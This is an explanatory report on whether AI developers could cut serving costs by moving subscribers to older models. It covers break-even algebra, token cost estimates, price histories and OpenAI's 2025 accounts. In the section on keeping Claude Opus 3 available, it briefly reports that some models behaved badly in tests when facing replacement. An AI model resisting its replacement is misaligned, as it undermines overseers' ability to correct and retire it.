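# Could AI developers save money by moving subscribers to older models? Serving costs, revenue pressure and release decisions

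## The proposal and the costs it would change

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell access to large language models. These programs learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Consumers and small businesses mostly pay by monthly subscription. OpenAI's main plans cost $20, $100 and $200 a month, each with a usage limit. Every few months the companies release a new generation of models. Subscribers to at least the more expensive plans usually get these models without a price increase.

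Subscribers pay the same $20 whichever model produces the answers. If an older model, meaning one that a newer generation has replaced at the top of the range, costs less to run, the company could give subscribers that model and keep the difference. This would widen its margins without an announced price increase. Companies are under pressure to find such savings. As Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported in March 2026, low-cost subscriptions are among the most heavily subsidised things they sell, and investors in a stock-market listing will want wider margins.

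The saving disappears if the older model is no cheaper to run or if too many subscribers cancel. The number of cancellations that would erase the saving depends on what those subscribers cost to serve.

### Training, serving and the flat fee

An AI company pays for R&D compute, which covers training a model and the experiments that lead up to it, on which it spends heavily. It then pays for inference, or serving, each time the trained model answers someone. Moving subscribers to an older model changes only the serving bill, which at some companies is the smaller of the two. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The gap was far wider at Z.ai, a Chinese developer. According to its listing documents, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9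 million on inference in the first half of 2025, and it would still have made a large loss if serving had been free.

Companies count usage in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that companies charge the most for output, a moderate amount for fresh input, and very little for input the system has stored from earlier in the conversation. In the spring of 2026 the leading companies charged $2 to $5 per million input tokens and $12 to $25 per million output tokens for their flagship models, according to *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Outsiders mostly have to estimate what the companies themselves spend to produce a token.

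Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before R&D, marketing and administration. Lee (2026), in *How to think about AI company finances*, explains it with a coffee shop. A cup sells for $4 and the beans cost $2, so the gross margin is 50%, even in a month when the shop sells too few cups to cover its rent. The shop can become profitable by selling more cups, but a business that loses money on each sale can't grow into profit. Lee's example is MoviePass, which in 2017 offered a film a day for $9.95 a month. In the first half of 2018, it collected $121 million in subscriptions and paid $313 million for the tickets.

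Like MoviePass, AI companies sell flat-rate subscriptions to something that costs them money with each use. They also sell the same models by the token through an API, which lets a customer's own software call the model. The proposal makes sense only under a flat fee, where the developer keeps any saving, because under usage-based billing the customer keeps it. Lindy, a startup that makes AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of over two dozen people. It then moved its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 at about a tenth of the cost, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Lindy saved millions of dollars, and Anthropic lost the revenue.

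Subscribers who pay the same flat fee also cost very different amounts to serve. Someone who asks ten short questions a day uses few tokens, while a programmer who sets an AI agent to work on a large body of code uses an enormous number, because the agent repeatedly reads files, reasons at length, writes code and tests it, sometimes overnight. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Anthropic said that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

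To measure how much usage the subscription plans allow, SemiAnalysis bought them and ran long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits. A $200 Claude plan yielded up to about $8,000 of tokens a month at API prices and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000, as Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reported in June 2026. The firm calculated that Anthropic stops making money on its plan once a subscriber uses 10% of the allowance, and OpenAI at 5.7%. Both percentages assume that API prices are four times what the tokens cost to produce, which DSHR's Blog (2026) called implausible. Under that assumption, a $200 fee covers the cost of $800 worth of tokens at API prices, which is 10% of $8,000. If API prices are only twice the cost, the fee covers $400 worth and Anthropic's threshold drops to 5%.

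Most subscribers stay well under the threshold, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, so light users in effect pay for heavy ones. Heavy use is still expensive for the business as a whole. Megalaa and colleagues roughly estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of its inference compute.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving compute in 2025. When a free user leaves, the company loses only some advertising income and the chance of a later subscription. Companies are therefore likely to economise on free users first, as OpenAI has done.

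### Four ways to spend less on a user

Discussions of "downgrades" tend to conflate four changes. A company can move the user to an older model or to a smaller model of the current generation, have the same model reason less before it answers, or reduce how much use the fee covers.

ChatGPT provides a clear but narrow example of subscribers using an older model. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of the end of October 2026, subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro are switched automatically to GPT-5.6, a previous-generation model. GPT-5.6 also remains in the menu for anyone who prefers it. Subscribers who choose the older model suit the proposal best, because they are unlikely to cancel over a model they asked for.

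Moving users to a smaller model differs from moving them to an older one, because the smaller model can be newer than the one it replaces. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in what was then its latest family, the default for free users and for Go, its cheapest paid plan. Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, so these users moved forward a generation. Within about a week of the change, OpenAI also lifted their limit on text messages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. The company had pushed the same groups towards its cheapest model once before, in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A smaller model can later become an older one too. Luna fell a generation behind when GPT-6 began to reach paying subscribers in the autumn.

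The third move keeps the same model but has it reason less. Current models write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, and that reasoning consists of output tokens, which are the expensive kind. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. Its own tests had found that medium effort produced slightly less intelligent work with much shorter waits. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives long delays as the reason for the change and doesn't mention saving money, though it notes that lower effort also made users' allowances last longer. Users complained that the tool had become less capable. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to see, and most users still left it at medium, but enough of the others objected that Anthropic restored the higher default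 on 7 April.

Tighter limits, the fourth move, fall mainly on heavy users. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to the statement Willison reproduced. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reported that subscribers who hit the limit could buy more usage at API rates, which moved their use beyond the limit from flat-rate to usage-based billing. OpenAI has since halved the usage on its $200 plan, according to Megalaa and colleagues. They point out that a company can also tighten a plan without announcing it, because subscribers see only a meter running from 0 to 100% and the company decides how fast each model moves it, though subscribers do notice eventually. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that ChatGPT users were complaining at the start of December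 2026 about a new shared allowance that GPT-6.2 could exhaust up to 40% faster, and that one user had lost a quarter of a five-hour quota in seven minutes.

Companies often combine these moves. When GPT-5.5 was current, subscribers on the $20 plan could send 160 messages every three hours and then got a smaller "mini" version until the limit reset, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. The drop from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 likewise combines an older model with a medium reasoning setting. So evidence that a company has cut its costs, or that its users have objected, is evidence about older models only if the users got an older model.

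### The break-even condition

A little algebra shows how much cancellation the proposal can stand. Let R be the monthly fee and c the average monthly cost of serving a subscriber, so that each subscriber contributes R − c. The company moves a share d of the use, measured by its cost, to a model that costs k times as much for the same work. A k of 0.5 means half the cost. The saving per subscriber is

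s = d(1 − k)c

and each subscriber who stays now contributes R − c + s. If a fraction x of subscribers cancels because of the change, the company comes out ahead only when (1 − x)(R − c + s) is greater than R − c. Rearranging gives the condition

x < s / (R − c + s).

If a $20 monthly plan costs $8 to serve, moving 60% of the use to a model that costs half as much saves 0.6 × 0.5 × $8, or $2.40 per subscriber. Each subscriber then contributes $14.40 a month instead of $12. A little over 83 subscribers now contribute the $1,200 that 100 did before, so the company can lose about 17% of its subscribers without reducing the total. If the plan costs only $3 to serve, the saving is 90 cents, each subscriber's contribution rises from $17 to $17.90, and the company can lose only about 5%.

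| Cost to serve (c) | Gross margin | Saving at k = 0.5 | Break-even loss of subscribers at k = 0.5 | Break-even loss at k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 85% | $0.90 | 5% | 2% |
| $8 | 60% | $2.40 | 17% | 7% |
| $14 | 30% | $4.20 | 41% | 22% |

These rows are hypothetical, but the pattern holds generally. The higher a plan's margin, the fewer cancellations it takes to wipe out the savings. A profitable plan has small serving costs to cut, and the company loses more profit with each subscriber who leaves. The proposal therefore looks best for a company that barely covers its serving costs and gets worse as those costs fall.

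The result also depends on k. If the older model is only 20% cheaper instead of 50%, the number of cancellations the company could absorb in these examples before losing money falls by 47% to 59%. If k is above 1, s is negative and the move loses money even if nobody cancels. With k at 1.2 and c at $8, the company would pay 96 cents more per subscriber each month to provide a worse product. k can exceed 1 because newer models are sometimes cheaper to run than the ones they replace.

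The condition depends on the total loss of subscribers, but companies usually track churn, the share who cancel in a given period. If new sign-ups arrive at a steady rate, the number of subscribers settles at monthly sign-ups divided by monthly churn. A rise in churn from 5% to 6% a month therefore eventually shrinks the total by a sixth, which reaches the 17% limit in the first example. In the second example, a rise from 5% to about 5.3% is enough to reach the limit. A company would have trouble spotting a change that small in its own data, at least for the first few months.

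The effect on profit also depends on which users leave. Suppose the $8 average comes from 80 light users who cost $3 each and 20 heavy users who cost $28 each. If only light users cancel, the company loses $17.90 of profit on each, and the gain is gone after about 13 departures. Heavy users contribute just 40 cents each after the change, so losing all 20 would reduce profit by only $8. Heavy users are probably more likely to leave, since they push the models hardest. On this arithmetic a company might be glad to see them go, but they also tend to be the most vocal. Megalaa and colleagues report that OpenAI's generous allowances have repeatedly forced Anthropic to walk back planned cuts to its own subscriptions, for fear of public opinion.

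The formula also treats s as cash, which is right only if the company can stop paying for the chips it frees or has a better use for them. Some contracts for computing capacity require payment whether or not the company uses the chips.

### Why the answer bears on safety

A developer may want to delay releasing a finished model to test it for dangerous abilities or to build safeguards against misuse, such as filters, monitoring or restricted access. During the delay, its subscribers use an older model while rivals keep releasing new ones. The company loses little revenue if subscribers accept this, but if they would leave, each month of delay costs it money, and the cost rises with the margin on each lost subscriber.

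There is reason to expect some subscribers to leave. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that switching between AI providers is easy and that a company which stopped training better models would lose its market share. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, estimated that customer retention falls between that of mobile games and social networks, and that a top model typically keeps its lead for about 41 days. Sevilla and colleagues compared frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, to infrastructure that loses its value quickly. Financial analysts have started to examine the trade-off directly. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models.

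Withholding a new model is milder than taking away a current one, and subscribers may well forgive it more easily. Dissatisfied subscribers would also have nowhere better to go if every company delayed its new models, rather than just one.

Comparisons of old and new models provide evidence about k, while OpenAI's 2025 accounts and Anthropic's 2026 prospectus show how large the serving bill is and how much of it a company could avoid. Changes to ChatGPT's default model and Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Fable 5 to its more expensive subscriptions give some idea of how customers respond. The safety limits on Anthropic's strongest models, and a proposal that companies stop training and sell the models they have, are relevant to whether a developer can afford to wait.

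## Whether an older model is cheaper to run

The break-even condition depends on k, the older model's cost relative to the newer one's for the same work. Outsiders have to estimate k from how the hardware works and from price lists, which show only what customers pay. On this evidence, k can be as low as 0.5 or as high as 3 or 4.

### What sets the cost of a token

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, stored in the memory of specialised chips. To produce one token of an answer, the chips fetch the parameters from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) calculates the cost of a token from these two steps.

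Fetching is slow, but one fetch can serve many users. Operators therefore collect requests into a batch and produce the next token for all of them together. Let N be the number of parameters, p the bytes each one takes up, b the batch size, M the bytes a chip can read per second and A the operations it can do per second. A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower step sets the pace, and each token takes up

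max( pN / (bM), 2N / A )

seconds of the chip's time. A larger batch shrinks the first term, the reading time, until it drops below the second. The two are equal when b = pA / (2M), which is about 300 requests for the H100, the Nvidia chip in most of Erdil's examples. Beyond that point a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer.

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes, and an H100 chip needs about 5 milliseconds to read it. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $2.70 when it serves one user at a time, 9 cents when it serves 30 at once, and just under one cent when it serves 300. These are theoretical minimums, but the proportions show why an old model that few people still use can cost more per token than a popular new one.

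A model with more parameters requires more reading from memory and more arithmetic. Many recent models limit the arithmetic with mixture of experts, a design that divides most of the parameters into groups ("experts") and uses only a few groups for each token. The amount of arithmetic then depends on the active parameters, the ones a given token uses. The reading shrinks much less, because different tokens in a batch need different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight, a batch of 32 tokens will need nearly all of them.

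A model of this kind is therefore cheap to run only when it handles many requests at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are active. By Erdil's formula, its cost would reach the minimum at a batch of roughly 10,000 requests, instead of 300. Operators use smaller batches, partly because the chips also have to exchange data and large batches slow that down. Erdil's preferred setup for the earlier DeepSeek-V3 handles 247 requests at a time on 54 chips.

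Users share a model's parameters, but each conversation also needs its own memory. The system stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. Llama 3 70B, a larger model in Meta's series, needs about a third of a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills about 40% of an H100's memory and leaves little room to batch it with others. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version, which requires four times as much arithmetic in the step that compares each token with earlier ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only about 5 kilobytes per token. Older designs are therefore at the greatest disadvantage in long coding sessions.

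Input is cheaper than output because the whole text is available from the start, so one fetch of the parameters can serve thousands of input tokens, even from a single user. Output tokens must be generated one at a time, since each depends on the one before. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed output at five times the price of input for every model in its table. Reusing stored input cost 2.5% to 10% of the normal input price. Work that could wait was half price, presumably because Anthropic can use it to fill batches when demand is low.

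Better chips make old and new models alike cheaper to run, so they affect k less. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raises the speed available at a given cost per token by about 25%. Software can bring larger gains. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, about doubles the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost. An old model can benefit too, but engineers have to adapt it, and they usually have more urgent work.

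With all of this included, Erdil's model estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, costs $4.53 per million tokens and DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, costs $1.10 on the same chips, which would make k about 4. Some of the gap comes from assuming that GPT-4 uses 16 bits per parameter and DeepSeek-V3 uses 8, and GPT-4's size is an estimate by outside analysts. Llama 3 70B is eight months older than DeepSeek-V3, but its estimated cost is $0.27, a quarter as much. It is also a much smaller and weaker model.

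### Two models of the same age

Models released around the same time can differ even more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both came out in spring 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but a common guess for a frontier model of that time is about 1 trillion active parameters.

The guess comes from working backwards from the computing used in training. A data centre drawing 300 megawatts for three months can do about 10^27 operations. At 120 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with a little over 1 trillion active parameters. A tenth of the computing, which may well be closer to the truth, gives about 370 billion.

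The cost of processing input depends on the amount of arithmetic. Processing a million tokens with 50 billion active parameters takes 10^17 operations. A chip in Nvidia's GB200 system can do about 10^16 low-precision operations a second. At 60% of that speed, the work takes 17 seconds and costs 2 cents if the chip costs $4.30 an hour. The trillion-parameter model takes 20 times as long.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Frontier model |
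|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | about 50 billion | 1 trillion (a guess) |
| Estimated cost of 1 million input tokens | $0.02 | $0.40 |
| List price of 1 million input tokens | $1.74 | $5 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| List price of 1 million output tokens | $3.48 | $25 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

If the frontier model had 370 billion parameters, its input would cost about 15 cents, still seven times as much as DeepSeek's. The gap is probably wider for output. If long conversations also keep the trillion-parameter model's batches two to five times smaller than they should be, its output would cost 40 to 100 times as much as DeepSeek's.

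These costs are far below what any operator pays. They leave out idle chips and the extra arithmetic that long conversations require, and on older H100s DeepSeek's cost rises from 2 cents to 6. Prices also follow costs only loosely. On these assumptions, DeepSeek's input costs a twentieth as much as the frontier model's, but its list price is about a third of Opus 4.7's. DeepSeek itself charged a quarter of its list price until the end of May 2026, so an estimate of the model's running cost based on its price would have changed in June.

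### What successive price lists show

Price lists are still the best public record of how one company's models compare. The table draws on the June and October 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Pricing* page and on its product pages *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Opus 5.5*. Opus was long Anthropic's top tier, until the company added the more expensive Fable above it in June 2026. Sonnet and Haiku are smaller than Opus. The last column gives the value k would have if prices were proportional to costs and both models used the same number of tokens.

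| Older model | Newer model | Older output price (per million tokens) | Newer output price | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | $75 | $25 | 3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | $15 | $10 | 1.5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | $25 | $20 | 1.25 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 | $50 | $40 | 1.25 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | $25 | $25 | 1.0 |
| Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | $4 | $5 | 0.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | $25 | $50 | 0.5 |

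Within a tier, an older model usually costs customers at least as much as its successor, though Haiku is an exception. The older model is much cheaper only when the newer one belongs to a higher tier.

Cost depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token. From Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic's models split text into smaller pieces, so the same text can take up to 35% more tokens. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have the same price per token, but a document that costs $1 on Opus 4.6 can cost up to $1.35 on Opus 4.7, which lowers the implied k to about 0.74.

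A newer model may also need far fewer tokens to finish a job. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reported that, in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5 on a software repair benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. If Sonnet needs a million output tokens for a job, they cost $15, while the 240,000 that Opus needs cost $6. Sonnet, the older and smaller model, therefore costs two and a half times as much for that job despite being 40% cheaper per token. At high effort, Opus scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Sonnet with 48% fewer tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*. The same job would then cost $13, which is only slightly less than with Sonnet.

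The comparison can shift further for coding agents, which use stored input heavily, because Anthropic has cut the price of stored input faster than its other prices. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's base prices but charged 75% less for stored input. At list prices, a coding session that rereads 2 million stored tokens, reads 100,000 new ones and writes 50,000 costs $5.50 on Fable 5 and $3.20 on Fable 5.2, before the charge for storing the text. The implied k is 1.7, well above the 1.25 in the table.

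None of this proves that Opus 4.1 cost Anthropic three times as much to run as Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have earned a larger margin on the older model and given it up when competition increased. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) concludes that the premium on reasoning models reflected market power more than cost. Du gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was priced at $15 per million input tokens. DeepSeek entered the same market in early 2025 with R1 at $0.55.

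The prices of older models also tend not to change. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found only one case in their data of a developer changing the price of an existing proprietary model. If Anthropic's engineers had made Opus 4.1 much cheaper to run after its release, its list price would probably have stayed the same. In October 2026 it was still listed at $15 and $75, while Opus 5.5 was listed at $4 and $20. The implied values of k in the table could therefore be too high for models whose successors were cheaper from the start.

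### The rising price of record performance

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of a whole task, which accounts for differences in how many tokens models use. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for that model, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a set of mathematics competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They then estimated how the cost changed over time for models with the same score.

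The price of achieving a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The estimate was 5.3 for the science questions and 11.7 for the mathematics. The software estimate was 4.7, but it is based on 13 observations and is uncertain enough to be compatible with no fall. Part of the decline came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better methods. They estimated this from open-weight models, since anyone can host those and margins on them are thin.

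Over the same period, the price of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Each token became cheaper, but record-setting models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as much computing, setting it costs ten times as much. The range is wide partly because few models hold a record, so the study's frontier samples contain only five to seven models per benchmark.

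Du found a similar split in token prices. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.6 years for mid-priced models, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. But Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model leaves the category if its price falls below that threshold, so some of the stability comes from the definition.

Both trends affect k. If subscribers get the record-holder at full effort, last year's record-holder may well do their work for less, although not as well. But a company content to offer last year's quality can get it from a current model instead. If the price of reaching a given score falls 5-fold a year, matching a year-old model's score with the cheapest current model costs about a fifth of what that score cost when the old model was new. Serving the old model at its old price would forgo most of that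 saving.

A newer model can match an older one at a lower price within weeks. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, at a list price 60% lower, and describes it as performing at the same level on most work. When OpenAI moved its free users to a different model, it chose Luna, a small, newer model, instead of an old flagship.

### Keeping Claude Opus 3 running

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and has deliberately kept it available to subscribers, which developers rarely do with old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promised to preserve the parameters of every model the company had released publicly, for as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it. It gave four reasons: some users prefer an old model, researchers want to study it, the models might conceivably have interests of their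 own, and some had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Preserving the parameters costs little, since they only need storage. Keeping a model available to users costs much more, and Anthropic wrote that this cost grows "roughly linearly with the number of models we serve".

Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app, and on the API by request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes this decision to the model's character, which many users and researchers loved, and doesn't present it as a way to save money. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter after it asked, in its retirement interview, for somewhere to publish its reflections. The company didn't promise to do the same for other models.

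The linear growth makes sense because some costs don't depend on how much people use a model. Its parameters have to stay in the memory of working chips for it to be available. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro fills 20 H100s, which cost about $350,000 a year at Erdil's $2 an hour. If its users generate 100 billion output tokens in that year, the equivalent of 27,000 people using 10,000 a day each, the reserved chips cost $3.50 per million tokens, about as much as the model's list price for output. If they generate only 1 billion, the cost is $350 per million.

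A reliable service also needs spare copies of the model, often in several regions. Engineers have to keep old code working as everything around it changes, move it to new chips, and fix its security flaws. They can use fewer chips by loading a little-used model only on request, but then users have to wait while it loads, and building such a system takes skilled people away from newer products.

Even with linear growth, each model can be inexpensive to run. Ten copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost $3.5 million a year in chips, about 0.13% of the $2.7 billion that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic spent on inference in 2025. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of one more model. The shortage of chips and engineers may be a stronger constraint than cost. Anthropic says on its *Model deprecations* page that it retires models to make room for new releases and hopes to make past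 models available again. At the start of December 2026, the page listed 16 active models and two more being phased out. Anthropic was about to retire Opus 4.5 after roughly 14 months and recommended that customers move to Opus 5.5, which costs them 20% less per token.

Cloud companies could take over the old models instead. Amazon and Google already host Claude and set their own retirement dates. In June 2026, Anthropic's price list showed Sonnet 4 as retired everywhere except on Amazon's and Google's services, and Opus 4 as retired everywhere except on Google's. A host with many customers can pool their demand to fill larger batches.

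But hosts have to weigh the same costs. GitHub (2026), which resells Claude through its coding assistant Copilot, announced that it would drop Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, while Anthropic was still serving all three. As an exception, it kept Sonnet 4.6 available to individual subscribers on annual plans so that they would still have a Sonnet model. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that some old models had become more expensive in their data, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. If Anthropic sent its own subscribers to a model on Amazon's chips, it would free some of its own capacity but would have to pay Amazon, so an answer would not necessarily cost less.

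### When the older model saves money

An older model is most likely to be cheaper to run just after a developer adds a larger one at the top of its range. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, which gives a cost ratio (k) of 0.5 if prices reflect costs. Anthropic was still serving Opus 4.8 to other customers, so requests from subscribers who stayed on it would have joined busy batches, and Anthropic would not have had to maintain an extra model for them.

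That opportunity lasted about six weeks, until Anthropic released Opus 5 at the same price as Opus 4.8. After that, Opus 4.8 was no cheaper at list price than a better model. A company that wants to spend less than its largest model costs can usually offer another current model. The exceptions are models like Haiku 3.5, whose successor is more expensive, or Opus 4.6, whose successor uses more tokens for the same text. The savings in those cases are smaller, 20% to 26% at list prices, and would make up for fewer cancellations.

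When the newer model is in the same tier and has a cheaper design, k is above 1 and the older model offers no savings. The same is true of any model once most of its users have left, however cheap it was to run when it was popular, because the chips reserved for it then serve too few people.

This also affects how much it costs a developer to delay a release. If the new model is larger than the current one, the developer avoids a higher serving bill while it waits, which offsets some of the revenue it may lose. If the new model is more efficient, waiting postpones a saving. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Anthropic spent about $225 million a month on inference in 2025. A successor that did all of that work for 20% less, the size of the price cut from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, would have saved $45 million for each month it arrived sooner.

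## OpenAI's 2025 accounts

How much a developer could save with an older model depends on its current serving costs. OpenAI's can be estimated from its 2025 accounts, which the company hasn't published. Ed Zitron, an independent journalist and persistent critic of the industry, made them public in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times, in *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*, confirmed the audited figures with people familiar with the matter. OpenAI declined to comment. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was inclined to reserve judgment on leaked numbers until the company files its own.

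### Revenue, costs and losses

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Owed to Microsoft for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 | 17.2 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

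OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers (cost of revenue), rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. R&D spending alone exceeded 2025 revenue by $6 billion. Even with no cost of revenue, OpenAI would have made an operating loss of $13.4 billion that year.

Just over half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, which supplies most of its computing and owns part of the company. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion listed under R&D went mainly to training models.

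OpenAI's net loss was $60.35 billion, much larger than its operating loss. The accounts assign $38.53 billion of the net loss to OpenAI itself and the rest to other owners. Most of the difference between the net and operating losses is an accounting charge. Before OpenAI changed its corporate structure in late 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into a stake, instead of ordinary shares. US accounting rules treat such rights as a debt and require the company to revalue them as its own value rises. If an investor's $1 billion stake rises to $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss without paying out any money.

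Zitron lists $41.55 billion of these revaluations. The Financial Times' source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, perhaps after removing the part attributable to other owners, and didn't expect it to recur. The same source put the 2025 loss at $8 billion, excluding the charge and other non-cash expenses such as staff shares and computing credits from Microsoft. If moving subscribers to older models reduced only the computing that OpenAI pays for with credits, it wouldn't save cash straight away.

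### Paying users and free users

Subscribers account for only part of OpenAI's serving costs. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users and about $4 billion on free ones. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million paid. Serving a free user therefore cost about 40 cents a month, and the total was large because there were so many of them.

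The $4.5 billion is consistent with another leaked figure. The Information reported that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025. Spending $4.5 billion to earn $13.07 billion gives a margin of 66% for 2025 as a whole. Bergen (2025), in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*, added that OpenAI had a better compute margin than Anthropic on paid accounts, but Anthropic was more efficient in its server spending overall. OpenAI's huge number of free users would explain at least some of Anthropic's overall advantage.

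OpenAI doesn't disclose where it records free users' inference. Cost of revenue can't include all of it, because Sacra's *OpenAI*, a research firm's profile of the company, puts total inference for 2025 at $8.4 billion, $0.9 billion more than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue. Cost of revenue probably also includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, reportedly 20%, or about $2.6 billion, since accounting rules would normally place it there. Adding the $4.5 billion for paying users' inference brings the total to $7.1 billion, which would leave at most about $0.4 billion for free users.

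Sevilla and colleagues infer that OpenAI records the cost of free users under sales and marketing, since a free chatbot is its main advertising. They noticed that early press reports put the company's 2024 marketing bill at $300 million, while a later one implied about $1 billion. Including the cost of inference for free users would explain the difference, and the audited 2024 figure of $1.11 billion matches the later report. If they are right, free users account for about $4 billion of the $5.73 billion that OpenAI spent on sales and marketing in 2025.

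This is hard to reconcile with the payments to Microsoft, only $527 million of which fall under sales and marketing. Either other suppliers, such as Oracle, served most of the free users, or OpenAI recorded much of the cost of serving them elsewhere. Marketing is the most likely place for some of the $4 billion, but the leaked accounts don't show that all of it is there.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, instead includes the cost of free users, which it estimates at about $2.9 billion, in OpenAI's 33% gross margin. But 33% is an "adjusted" figure that OpenAI uses internally, and it implies costs of $8.8 billion, compared with the audited $7.5 billion. OpenAI could count free users in the adjusted margin and still leave them out of the audited cost of revenue. The audited margin improved in 2025, while the adjusted margin fell from 40% to 33%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion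 to its cash burn forecast* reported. It attributed the fall to computing capacity that OpenAI had to buy at short notice and at higher prices.

### A higher estimate of the serving bill

Documents that Zitron obtained earlier suggest that inference cost far more. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reports that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference on Microsoft's Azure cloud in the first nine months of 2025, including $3.65 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be $12.3 billion, or 94% of revenue.

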